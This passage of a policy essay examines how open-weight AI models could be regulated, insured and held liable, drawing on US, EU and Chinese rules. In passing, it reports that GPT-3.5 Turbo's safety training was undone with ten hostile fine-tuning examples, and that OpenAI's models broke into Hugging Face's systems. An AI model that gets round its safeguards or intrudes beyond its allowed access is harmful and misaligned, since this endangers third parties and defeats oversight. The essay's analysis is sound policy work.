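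This is a good argument against giving a publisher all of a service's duties. It is weaker against duties that apply before publication, when the publisher and the service each hold the only copy of their own model and can run the same tests. MacCarthy argues on these grounds that both should face equal review, and that a developer should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not it chooses to publish the weights. He sees no sense in exempting Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 from the testing that the closed Muse Spark 1.1 needed merely because Meta plans to publish it.

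The usual objection is that the tests would be pointless because people can remove an open model's safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* gives evidence for this. Researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20.

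MacCarthy's comparison is only partly convincing, because OpenAI could inspect the ten examples, refuse the job or withdraw the altered model, and nobody can do any of these things for a private copy of K3. A better answer is that removable safeguards are a reason to require a worst-case evaluation.

### Whether duties entrench the largest companies

Rules can protect the companies best able to afford compliance. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports his charge and notes that companies selling closed models would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. The July letter raises a related safety concern, that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

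How serious this is depends on the cost of the duty relative to the cost of the model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours of chip time to train, or about $6 million at the rental prices of early 2024. The most basic audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, at up to $600,000, would have added at most 10% to that. Meta could easily have paid this, but a university that had spent $60,000 on fine-tuning could not, so for the university the requirement would have been a ban in practice. But a rule could exempt small developers without exempting the largest ones.

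Wealthy companies also benefit from exemption. The letter's signatories include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and Nvidia sells chips both to people who run open models and to those who train closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition among companies that build applications, but not to reduce concentration in the markets for computing and specialised chips. OpenAI has an interest on both sides. It signed the letter and publishes an open-weight model, but Axios lists it with Anthropic among the companies that warn policymakers about powerful open weights. None of these interests is evidence of whether a particular test would prevent harm.

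### Copies and foreign releases

Supporters of exemption also argue that restrictions cannot work. They say that nobody can recall the models already in circulation, and that if one country forbids publication, developers in another will publish. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who writes that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the models.

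*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access can increase the danger. If a government closes legal access without offering an alternative, users may turn to unapproved tools, offshore providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can observe them. The paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before the US Justice Department broke it up. It also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

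These examples show that people evade controls on chips and office software, but neither involves a ban on model weights or measures how many people complied. MacCarthy expects a ban to reduce use even if some people ignore it, as bans on guns and child abuse images do. He argues that US law can reach repositories and cloud companies, and that most businesses would not look for an outlawed model on the dark web. As with removal from a repository, this argument is more convincing for businesses and very large models than for small models in the hands of a determined attacker.

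The argument from existing copies hardly applies to a model that nobody has published yet. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, no public copies existed to make the delay useless. "Somebody else will publish" is also a weak excuse for the company with the most capable open-weight model, because nobody else has published its equal yet. A rival may do so in four months, but defenders can fix a lot of software in that time.

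*The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that access limits and reporting duties can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and it supports evaluations before release. It therefore does not recommend that governments do nothing. Its preferred remedy is to build checks into AI chips. One of its proposed starting rules would have chips keep a signed record of training runs above a set amount of computation. That record would miss a fine-tune on a few dozen examples, although the paper describes changes that need so little computation as the most dangerous kind.

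### The 2024 advice to monitor

The US government once had a deliberate policy of waiting before restricting open weights. In July 2024, NTIA, the telecommunications agency, advised the Biden administration not to restrict them for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, possibly by limiting access to some models' weights.

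This was a reasonable response to the uncertainty that Kapoor and colleagues had described a few months earlier, but it depended on the government continuing to monitor and on developers supplying information. President Trump rescinded the order behind the report in January 2025, and no federal law required developers to produce the evidence NTIA wanted. Government institutes have since done some of the monitoring, including the tests of K3 and the GLM models. They can miss information that developers don't disclose, so a policy of waiting for evidence needs someone to have a duty to provide it.

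### The White House exemption

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that directs national security agencies to create classified tests for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) explains that the government can test a qualifying model for up to 30 days before its wider release. Participation is voluntary. According to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*, the order excludes mandatory licensing, and the programme gives the government no authority to delay a release.

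The White House finished the framework for these reviews in August but kept the text private, so outsiders know how it treats open weights only from press reports. Officials showed it to companies on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. It reportedly also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption for open models, citing three anonymous sources.

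*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies, while the definition Axios reported would leave out every open model. The difference may not matter much, since a Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, as saying the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3.

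The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they were considering adding open models. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text.

Leaving a model out of a voluntary review removes no legal duty, but it may deprive the developer of a government test that uses classified methods, which no private auditor could offer. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were also largely left out of the preview. A start-up preparing to publish its weights may therefore know less than Google does about which capabilities worry the government. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works.

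MacCarthy regards the programme as voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate might face export controls. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese models. He agrees with the campaign's opposition to a ban but not with the exemption from review. He wants Congress to make reviews permanent and mandatory, extend them to open weights, and keep any model that fails a review off the market.

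He also thinks the exemption gives up a bargaining advantage. If every model had to pass a safety review before entering the US market, China would have more reason to cooperate on risks such as biological weapons. The requirement would put some pressure on companies that sell access to their models, but less on a developer that gives its weights away, because it loses little direct income when Americans stop downloading them.

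### China's exemption for public technology

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

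Public technology is exempt because copies are permanent. Requiring a licence to export K3 would achieve nothing when anyone abroad can already download it. But the exemption does not cover weights that Moonshot has not yet published. If they fall under one of the 23 headings, the company might need a licence, even if a simplified one, before uploading them. A Chinese official could then refuse while the company still held the only copy, an opportunity the American review does not provide. The ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, but they govern which technology leaves the country, and an official could approve a dangerous model without asking for a safety test.

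## Liability and insurance when nobody controls the model

An insurer may ask for a safety test even where no official does, because it has to pay if the model causes harm. Suppose a bank buys liability insurance to cover the damages it would legally owe customers if its AI model sent payments to the wrong accounts. The insurer asks which model the bank runs, what the model can access and who has tested it, and may refuse cover until the bank requires an employee to approve large payments. A bank with a good audit then pays a lower premium than one with a bad audit, and a bank that does no testing may not find an insurer.

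To illustrate the strength of this incentive with invented figures, suppose a careless deployer has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million loss, and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. Before the insurer adds its own costs, their annual premiums would be $20,000 and $5,000. The $15,000 saving would pay for some testing, but not for the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, which costs $300,000 or more. At these probabilities, the saving would cover that audit within a year only if the possible loss were at least $20 million.

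Insurers have improved safety this way before. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurers founded the body that drafts many American fire codes, and that car insurers paid for crash tests. One AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), already requires customers to meet its own standard for AI agents, with an outside evaluation every quarter.

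Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, because an insurer can make money from a risk without reducing it. CSIS cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked few serious questions about security, and often reimbursed ransoms.

### Where release breaks the chain

A company that sells access to a model has a contract with each customer. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, according to CSIS. Such a company can also require customers to accept its insurer's conditions. An open-weight developer can write conditions into a licence, but it does not know who has downloaded the model and cannot check whether they comply.

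Insurers also need to know how much people use a product. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, sells cover for AI performance at a price that rises with use. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that regular reports from the customer help Munich Re notice a cluster of failures early. Moonshot could supply such reports for its own paid service but not for downloaded copies of Kimi K3.

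A company that charges for each request can raise its price slightly to cover its insurance premium. A free copy of the weights adds to the developer's risk but brings in no income, so the developer has to pay for insurance with money from another business.

Many people who handle open weights could not pay a large claim. A student with $10,000 in savings who publishes a derivative that causes $10 million in damage can lose little more than the $10,000. That gives the student little reason to pay for tests or buy $10 million of insurance. Large companies can face the same problem. CSIS reports that OpenAI has insurance for emerging AI risks up to about $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

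Open weights make a model easier for an insurer to evaluate. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, and the insurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models released in this way. By contrast, an insurer can hire somebody to test K3 without asking Moonshot, and the downloaded weights will not change during the policy year. A hospital that runs a downloaded model may therefore be easier to insure than the company that published it.

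### Who can owe damages

A deployer is often the easiest party to sue, because the victim knows who it is and may have a contract with it. Without a contract, the victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. The victim could sue a modifier that skipped obvious tests, or a host that ignored clear signs of abuse.

An injured party could also sue the original developer. Hacker and Holweg argue that a developer's duty of care can include safeguards against foreseeable alteration and misuse. They cite a 1995 Ohio case in which the court said that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect, although manufacturers are not liable for every misuse. Any open-weight developer can foresee that people will remove its model's refusals. But since no known safeguard survives enough fine-tuning, a court would have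 to decide whether reasonable care required better safeguards, a less dangerous model or no release. A developer with a sound worst-case evaluation would have a much better defence than one that had tested only the model as released.

A victim who knows who caused the harm may still struggle to get compensation. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing to strengthen the community's defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its report. OpenAI had admitted what happened, but if an unidentified person had been running a downloaded model, Hugging Face would have had nobody to sue.

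### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. It defines software as a product and gives AI systems as an example. It does not mention model weights and does not cover information, so a court might have to decide whether a bare file of weights is software or only information.

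Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Some will miss that deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Victims generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their state has turned it into law, so those in Austria may have to wait.

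The rules also don't cover products that reached the EU market before the deadline. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro were all public by November, so the 1985 rules probably still apply to them, unless a court treats each later download as a new supply. The new rules would apply to a medical device that contains K3 and first goes on sale in 2027.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain harms: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not count by themselves. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand would owe compensation for injuries but not for lost money. A customer whose payment K3 sent to the wrong account would therefore need another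 kind of claim. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the Directive at all. A person shown in fake sexual images might be able to claim for psychological harm, but would still have to show that the model was defective.

The Directive makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove the case fully, the victim may only need to show that a defect was likely and probably caused the harm. Disclosure helps most against a deployer or host, which may have logs. An original developer cannot disclose records of private use that it never had, though the victim's expert can run the same weights.

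### When a free model is a commercial product

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who uploads a translation model has no liability under it, and a university normally has none either. The exclusion changes little for them, because the Directive covers only products supplied commercially.

Liability is less clear when a company gives away its weights. The Directive does not treat uploading software to an open repository as commercial supply in itself, but it does cover products that a business supplies free of charge, such as in a sponsoring campaign. Moonshot sells access to K3, and the free weights advertise that service. A court could reasonably call the release commercial, but it could also accept that Moonshot was contributing to open research. Licences that forbid some uses, such as Llama's, add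 another difficulty because the Directive describes open-source licences as letting anyone freely run and change the software.

As inno3's *open source and ai three european regulations three logics one ecosystem* explains, the EU AI Act's exemption depends on the licence and on what the developer publishes, whereas the Directive's depends on how the developer supplies the software. Moonshot could in principle qualify for one and not the other.

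A company that builds a free model into a product takes on the liability. Suppose a manufacturer puts a university's open-weight model into a bedside monitor, and the model misreads a chart and causes an injury. The patient can claim from the manufacturer but not from the university, which never placed the model on the market. If a company had supplied the model commercially and the model was defective, the patient could claim the full amount from either the manufacturer or the supplier. Whichever paid could then try to recover a share from the other.

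This gives the monitor's manufacturer good reason to test any free component, and the manufacturer's insurer good reason to ask about it. It also protects volunteers, who could not have paid damages anyway. But it does not help someone harmed by a person using a free model privately, because no commercial product is involved.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU can also be liable under the Directive. If the victim cannot identify a liable party in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Nobody has settled whether a model repository counts as a distributor. The AI Act makes the victim's search harder because it excuses qualifying open-source developers from appointing a representative if their models are below the systemic-risk level.

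### Modified models and the manufacturer's control

Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a new model provider under the AI Act to also become a manufacturer under the Directive. If courts also adopted the Commission's one-third computing threshold, very few modifiers would qualify as manufacturers. Under Hacker and Holweg's own test, changing the weights to remove a model's refusals would usually be enough to qualify.

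If no product-safety rule sets a threshold, the Directive treats a change as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. An open-weight developer that runs a worst-case evaluation has foreseen that people will remove the safeguards, so the evaluation could help a commercial modifier argue that removing them was not a substantial change.

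The Directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it, and an open-source licence authorises everybody to modify the model. On a literal reading, every derivative of a model under such a licence could be within the original developer's control, even if the developer never learns that it exists. The developer could then lose its usual defence that the defect appeared after release. The modifier would avoid the rule on substantial modification, though it might still count as a manufacturer if it sold the derivative under its own name.

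A court might well reject this reading, because the Directive's introduction states that a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition possible or failing to forbid it. A licence, however, expressly grants permission.

The ability to supply updates also counts as control. Moonshot can publish a corrected version of K3, but cannot make anyone install it. The Directive's introduction says that a manufacturer should not be liable for the lack of a security update that it supplied but the owner failed to install. An open-weight developer that learns of a serious flaw would therefore be wise to publish a corrected version and announce it widely.

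A modifier that counts as a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product the modification did not affect. This defense makes sense for a car with new brakes, but fine-tuning can slightly change every weight in a model, so there may be no unaffected part to point to.

### The withdrawn directive and the new calls for liability

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission formally withdrew it on 16 July 2025, according to CSIS. Victims of defamation, discrimination or financial loss therefore still depend mainly on national laws, which vary by country.

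The withdrawal matters more because product liability may lead to few successful claims. CSIS notes that the 1985 rules produced few cases, and quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the revision keeps the limitations that made the old rules ineffective.

Interest in liability revived after the summer's incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in an October interview that Europeans were not fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Later that month, the European Parliament split over liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members asked for a new liability law, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was enough.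 But the Act's fines go to public authorities and do not compensate anyone.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. For open weights, such a framework would have to specify whether it covers the company that developed and published the model or the one that ran it. If it covers the developer, it would also need a rule for derivatives, since the attack might come from a modified version the developer had never seen.

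Some American states are using liability to reward testing. From July 2027 Connecticut can license up to five independent organisations to verify AI systems, and a company whose deployment passes can use the result as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would presume that a verified company is not liable for the harms the verification covered. CSIS favours such schemes, but Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for CSIS's research.

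Connecticut's approach suits a hospital that runs an open-weight model, because the verifier can examine the hospital's installation. Ohio's approach could be risky if it protected the original developer. A verifier might approve a model with its safeguards in place, and a person harmed by an "uncensored" derivative might then have to overcome a presumption based on tests of the original model. Law professor Gabriel Weil has also warned that developers would shop for lenient verifiers, as banks once did with credit rating agencies.

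### What insurers now exclude

Many American insurers are preparing to stop covering AI while legislators debate who should be liable. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies on 1 January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of large insurers' requests. Insurers that receive approval may not use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it.

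Insurance exclusions for AI can be very broad. One endorsement from the insurer W. R. Berkley excludes any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. This could be a particular problem with open-weight models, because a company may not know that it uses one. If a software supplier has built in a renamed derivative of a Chinese model without disclosing it, the customer might not learn that it was using the model, or that it isn't insured for the claim, until it is sued.

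Other policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. A policy against hacking might pay when an AI agent breaks into a customer's system, or the insurer might argue that an agent is not a "user" under the policy's definition. A deployer with silent cover has no conditions to meet and gets no discount for testing, so the insurance gives it little reason to be more careful.

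### Why AI fails the tests of insurability

Insurers often judge a new risk against nine criteria that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Five concern the losses: whether they are random, how large one could be, how large they are on average, how often they happen, and whether the customer knows much more than the insurer. Two concern whether premiums and limits on cover are acceptable to the market. The last two concern public policy and the law.

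The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, applied these criteria to generative AI in 2025 and judged that AI failed three, was under strain on five and passed one. CSIS builds its case on this assessment but is inconsistent about which three criteria AI failed. It always lists the largest possible loss and the gap in knowledge, but it gives the third as frequency in its summary and as average loss in its detailed discussion.

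Losses and claims over false content generated by AI systems have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $110 million, in a defamation claim against Google. An insurer cannot estimate an average loss or set a sensible premium from figures like these. CSIS regards the most basic failure as insurers' inability to see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist.

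An insurer can learn more about an open-weight model than about a closed one, but less about its users. The largest possible loss is also greater, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release. It is almost impossible to estimate how often losses will occur when private misuse leaves no record of which model somebody used.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American scholars of insurance law, think such worries will prove exaggerated. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. They may be right about deployers, who are ordinary business customers. Their argument is weaker for the original developer of an open-weight model, which could face claims from people it has never dealt with.

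### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues examined what the market offers by comparing 55 threats, from false statements by a chatbot to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations separately and discussed any disagreements.

| Public position on the threat | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
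|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

These figures probably overstate the protection available. The team worked mostly from public material, including marketing pages, and counted a threat as covered if an insurer named it there. The actual contract might differ, and the team treats its figure for express cover as an upper limit.

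Insurers also do not necessarily cover the most common threats. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. It found no recorded incidents of model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, yet seven products covered it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

The survey lists 55 threats and 26 insurance products, none specific to open-weight models, so it shows no public underwriting terms for them. Insurers may still use such terms in private contracts. The closest listed threat is a missing record of which AI models and components a product contains, and none of the insurance products expressly covers it.

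According to CSIS, the insurer AXA XL has a policy that covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not users of outside services such as ChatGPT. A hospital that fine-tunes K3 and runs it on its own machines falls between the two. It controls the installation, but it cannot tell the insurer what was in Moonshot's training data. A useful policy for the hospital could therefore specify the model file by its hash, list the tools the model may use, and require new tests after every fine-tune.

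### One flaw in 10,000 products

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because a bad year for one customer is then usually a normal year for the others. Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 1% chance this year of losing $1 million. The expected total is:

10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $100 million

The standard deviation measures how far the total typically strays from that figure. If the losses are independent, it is:

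$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10 million

An insurer that held $130 million would almost always have enough. Now suppose that all 10,000 deployers use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a single flaw hits them all. The expected total is still $100 million, but the standard deviation becomes:

10,000 × $1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $1 billion

On average, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $10 billion in the other year, which equals a hundred years of premiums at $100 million a year.

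Real losses would fall between these extremes, but a weak link is enough to cause trouble. If ρ is the correlation between any two deployers' losses, the standard deviation is:

$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 9,999ρ))

With ρ at only 0.01, this comes to about $100 million, ten times the figure for independent losses.

Leung and colleagues call dependence on a few foundation models the only really new insurability problem in their survey, and they found no product that covers the combined loss across many policyholders. They mostly discuss companies that provide a model as a service. Open weights reduce this risk in some ways and increase it in others. If one host fails, a deployer can move the same model to another, and one bad update cannot reach everyone at once. Deployers also run different compressed and fine-tuned versions, so a flaw may not affect them all equally. But a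 flaw in the original weights can survive in thousands of derivatives, and no central operator can repair them.

An insurer may cover one company that uses Composer 2 and another that uses Kimi K2.5 without knowing that the first model came from the second. Xu and colleagues' work on vanishing licence terms suggests that records of a model's origin are often incomplete. An insurer could limit how many of its policies depend on the same original model by asking every customer which model theirs came from, though some customers would not know.

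### Four ways to pay for the harm

No arrangement repairs every broken link. The table compares four ways of making sure that money is available.

| Arrangement | Who pays in advance | What the party providing the money can check | Main gap for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer insurance | The organisation using the model | One installation and its controls | People harmed by private or anonymous users |
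| Compulsory developer insurance | The original developer | Tests and records before release | Cover may end while copies remain in use |
| Bond | The original developer, through a guarantor | Mainly the developer's finances | The fixed sum may be far too small |
| Pooled fund | Many companies, through a levy | Little about any one model | Careful companies subsidise careless ones |

Of the four options, deployer insurance is the most practical for ordinary accidents, because a deployer has customers, income and records. It is also the only one already sold specifically for AI, although the specialist policies CSIS describes cap coverage at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A legislature could make it compulsory for dangerous uses, as Massachusetts did for cars in 1927. Because criminals do not buy liability insurance, deployer insurance would not help the victim of a fraudster who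 runs a private copy of the model.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. For an open-weight developer, the insurer's main chance to influence safety would come before release, when it could demand a worst-case evaluation and refuse cover after a bad result. The insurer's approval would then be close to a private licence to publish. The requirement could be enforced even against foreign developers if repositories and hosts refused uninsured models, as ports refuse uninsured oil tankers. A developer could still release its weights through BitTorrent, however.

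Liability insurance held by the developer would have two serious weaknesses. A policy pays only what its holder legally owes, so it would pay a victim nothing if the law did not hold the developer responsible for derivatives. Policies also usually last a year, while claims under the EU Directive can arise for ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 for some slow-developing injuries. A developer could close or stop paying premiums long before then. The law would have to require cover for the whole period, and few insurers would want to price ten years of unknown uses.

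A surety bond can keep some money available for claims even if the developer goes bankrupt. Before release, a guarantor promises to pay claims up to a fixed sum if the developer fails to. If the guarantor has to pay, it then tries to recover the money from the developer. But a guarantor that expects repayment will examine the company's accounts more closely than its model. A bond large enough to matter could also stop a small company from publishing a harmless model, unless the sum depended on the model's abilities.

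Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money and lose it if a defined disaster occurs, which lets insurers pass on losses too large for them to hold. Leung and colleagues explain that no such bond exists for AI because nobody has agreed on what should trigger a payout. They suggest an outage, the withdrawal of a new version, a suspension or a certain number of claims. The first three happen to a service, not a downloaded file, so a bond for open weights would probably have to rely on claims, which take longer to count.

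A pooled fund is the only one of the four that could readily pay a victim who cannot identify the wrongdoer. Many countries have similar funds for people hit by uninsured drivers. The EU Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent. The provision concerns defective products, so a country that wanted to cover deliberate misuse would need a broader scheme.

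A compensation fund financed by a levy on developers would still need proof that an AI model had caused the harm, which victims of private misuse will rarely have. The fund could accept claims without proof of which model was involved, but it would then pay for some harm that open-weight models did not cause. The levy would also have to vary with risk, since a flat charge would give developers no reason to test their models.

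The American system for nuclear accidents combines several of these arrangements to cover very large losses. Each operator carries its own insurance, the whole industry pays into a second layer after an accident, and the government backs both layers. A July 2026 report from AIUC and others, which CSIS cites, outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

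That would be enough on paper to cover the $10 billion loss in the example. After the first $500 million, 20 developers sharing the rest equally would owe $475 million each. That is almost a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in the American state laws, and a smaller company might close. Nuclear operators also have reactors that an inspector can find and shut down. An AI pool that collected money only after a disaster would depend on developers that might no longer exist, so it would need to collect at least part of the money before they published their weights.

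## Dividing the duties according to control

One option is to make each party answer for the choices it controls. Placing every duty on one kind of party, or on nobody, leaves some important choices to people who have no duty to make them carefully. An industry pool could pay victims, but it would not settle who should have prevented the harm.

### Buytaert's principle and Slater's version

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert proposes dividing the duties according to what each party controls. Model developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, distributors for showing that a file is intact and where it came from, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Several parties can share responsibility for one incident. If an AI agent deletes an article from a website, for example, the model produced the command, but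 the people who built the system decided whether the agent had permission and whether anyone could undo the deletion.

Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, and draws partly on that experience. He argues that the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws, but not for a stranger's use of its code on a fraudulent site. Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes a warning and tells site owners to upgrade. Buytaert publicly supports open weights, but he still assigns the original developer a duty to test.

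He once wanted a regulator for software like the one that approves drugs in the United States. He now prefers the rules for driving, under which carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers pass a test and bars need a licence. In many American states, a bar can also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts somebody. This extends the principle, because the bar doesn't control how its customer drives but is liable for serving him when it could see the danger. An inference host that ignores obvious signs of an attack is in a similar position, but a developer whose weights somebody downloaded a year ago had no chance to see those signs.

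Slater wants obligations to reflect a party's "actual knowledge and control", and opposes broad duties on developers to monitor what others do. California's age-checking law, for instance, appeared to make anyone who contributed code to an operating system or app responsible for age checks, until legislators clarified that it applied to complete operating systems and consumer apps. By the same reasoning, a volunteer who publishes a speech-recognition model should not have to handle complaints about every app that uses it.

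Duties after release, such as acting on a report of abuse, can sensibly depend on what the developer actually knows. A duty to test should depend instead on what a competent developer would have discovered, because otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by never finding out what its model can do.

### How Partnership on AI divides the work

Partnership on AI divides the duties in more detail among model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers. Providers, adapters and application developers correspond roughly to original developers, modifiers and deployers, and hosting services correspond roughly to repositories and inference hosts combined. For example, to limit nonconsensual sexual images, a provider can screen its training data, an adapter can add filters, a hosting service can moderate models made to produce them, and an application developer can let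 users report abuse.

Partnership on AI names one or more primary actors for each of its 15 measures. The original developer alone is the primary actor for seven of the ten preventive measures, including evaluations before release. But each of the five measures for detecting and responding to harm has two or three primary actors. Modifiers are primary actors for only one measure, safety precautions for a particular use.

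Responsibility is therefore clearest before release and least clear after something goes wrong. Partnership on AI warns that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" in this complex chain, and it asks providers, hosting services and application developers all to run channels for reporting incidents. A nurse who notices a dangerous answer could then report it to any of the three, with no guarantee that the recipient will tell the others.

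The guidance also distinguishes deliberate misuse from recklessness, which includes uninformed mistakes. Product safety rules can reduce mistakes by identifiable companies. Deliberate misuse may also call for protection outside the chain, such as better security at biology laboratories.

### The open-source software steward

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, gives some open-source organisations lighter duties than manufacturers. Slater explains that the Act largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but sets tailored rules for certain "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that provides lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer.

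A steward must write a security policy that covers how it handles vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. If it takes part in developing the software, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. A company that builds the software into a product it sells has a manufacturer's full duties, so the heavier work falls on a business that earns money from the product and can change it. Most of the Act applies only from December 2027, so there is little experience yet of how well this works.

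A similar status could suit non-profit model developers such as EleutherAI. They could publish their testing policy, accept reports of flaws and warn users, without having to monitor every copy. It would suit Moonshot less well, because Moonshot sells access to the models it publishes and can afford to do more.

The comparison is also limited for any developer, because a steward's warning helps a hospital that wants to correct a flaw but doesn't stop a criminal who wants the dangerous version. Exempting the maintainers of a software library from fines may be reasonable, but the same exemption would be too lenient for the developer of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

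### What China asks of developers and open-source communities

Chinese policy matters here because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are all Chinese. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260, a national standards committee, released the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second version focused much more on open-source models than the first.

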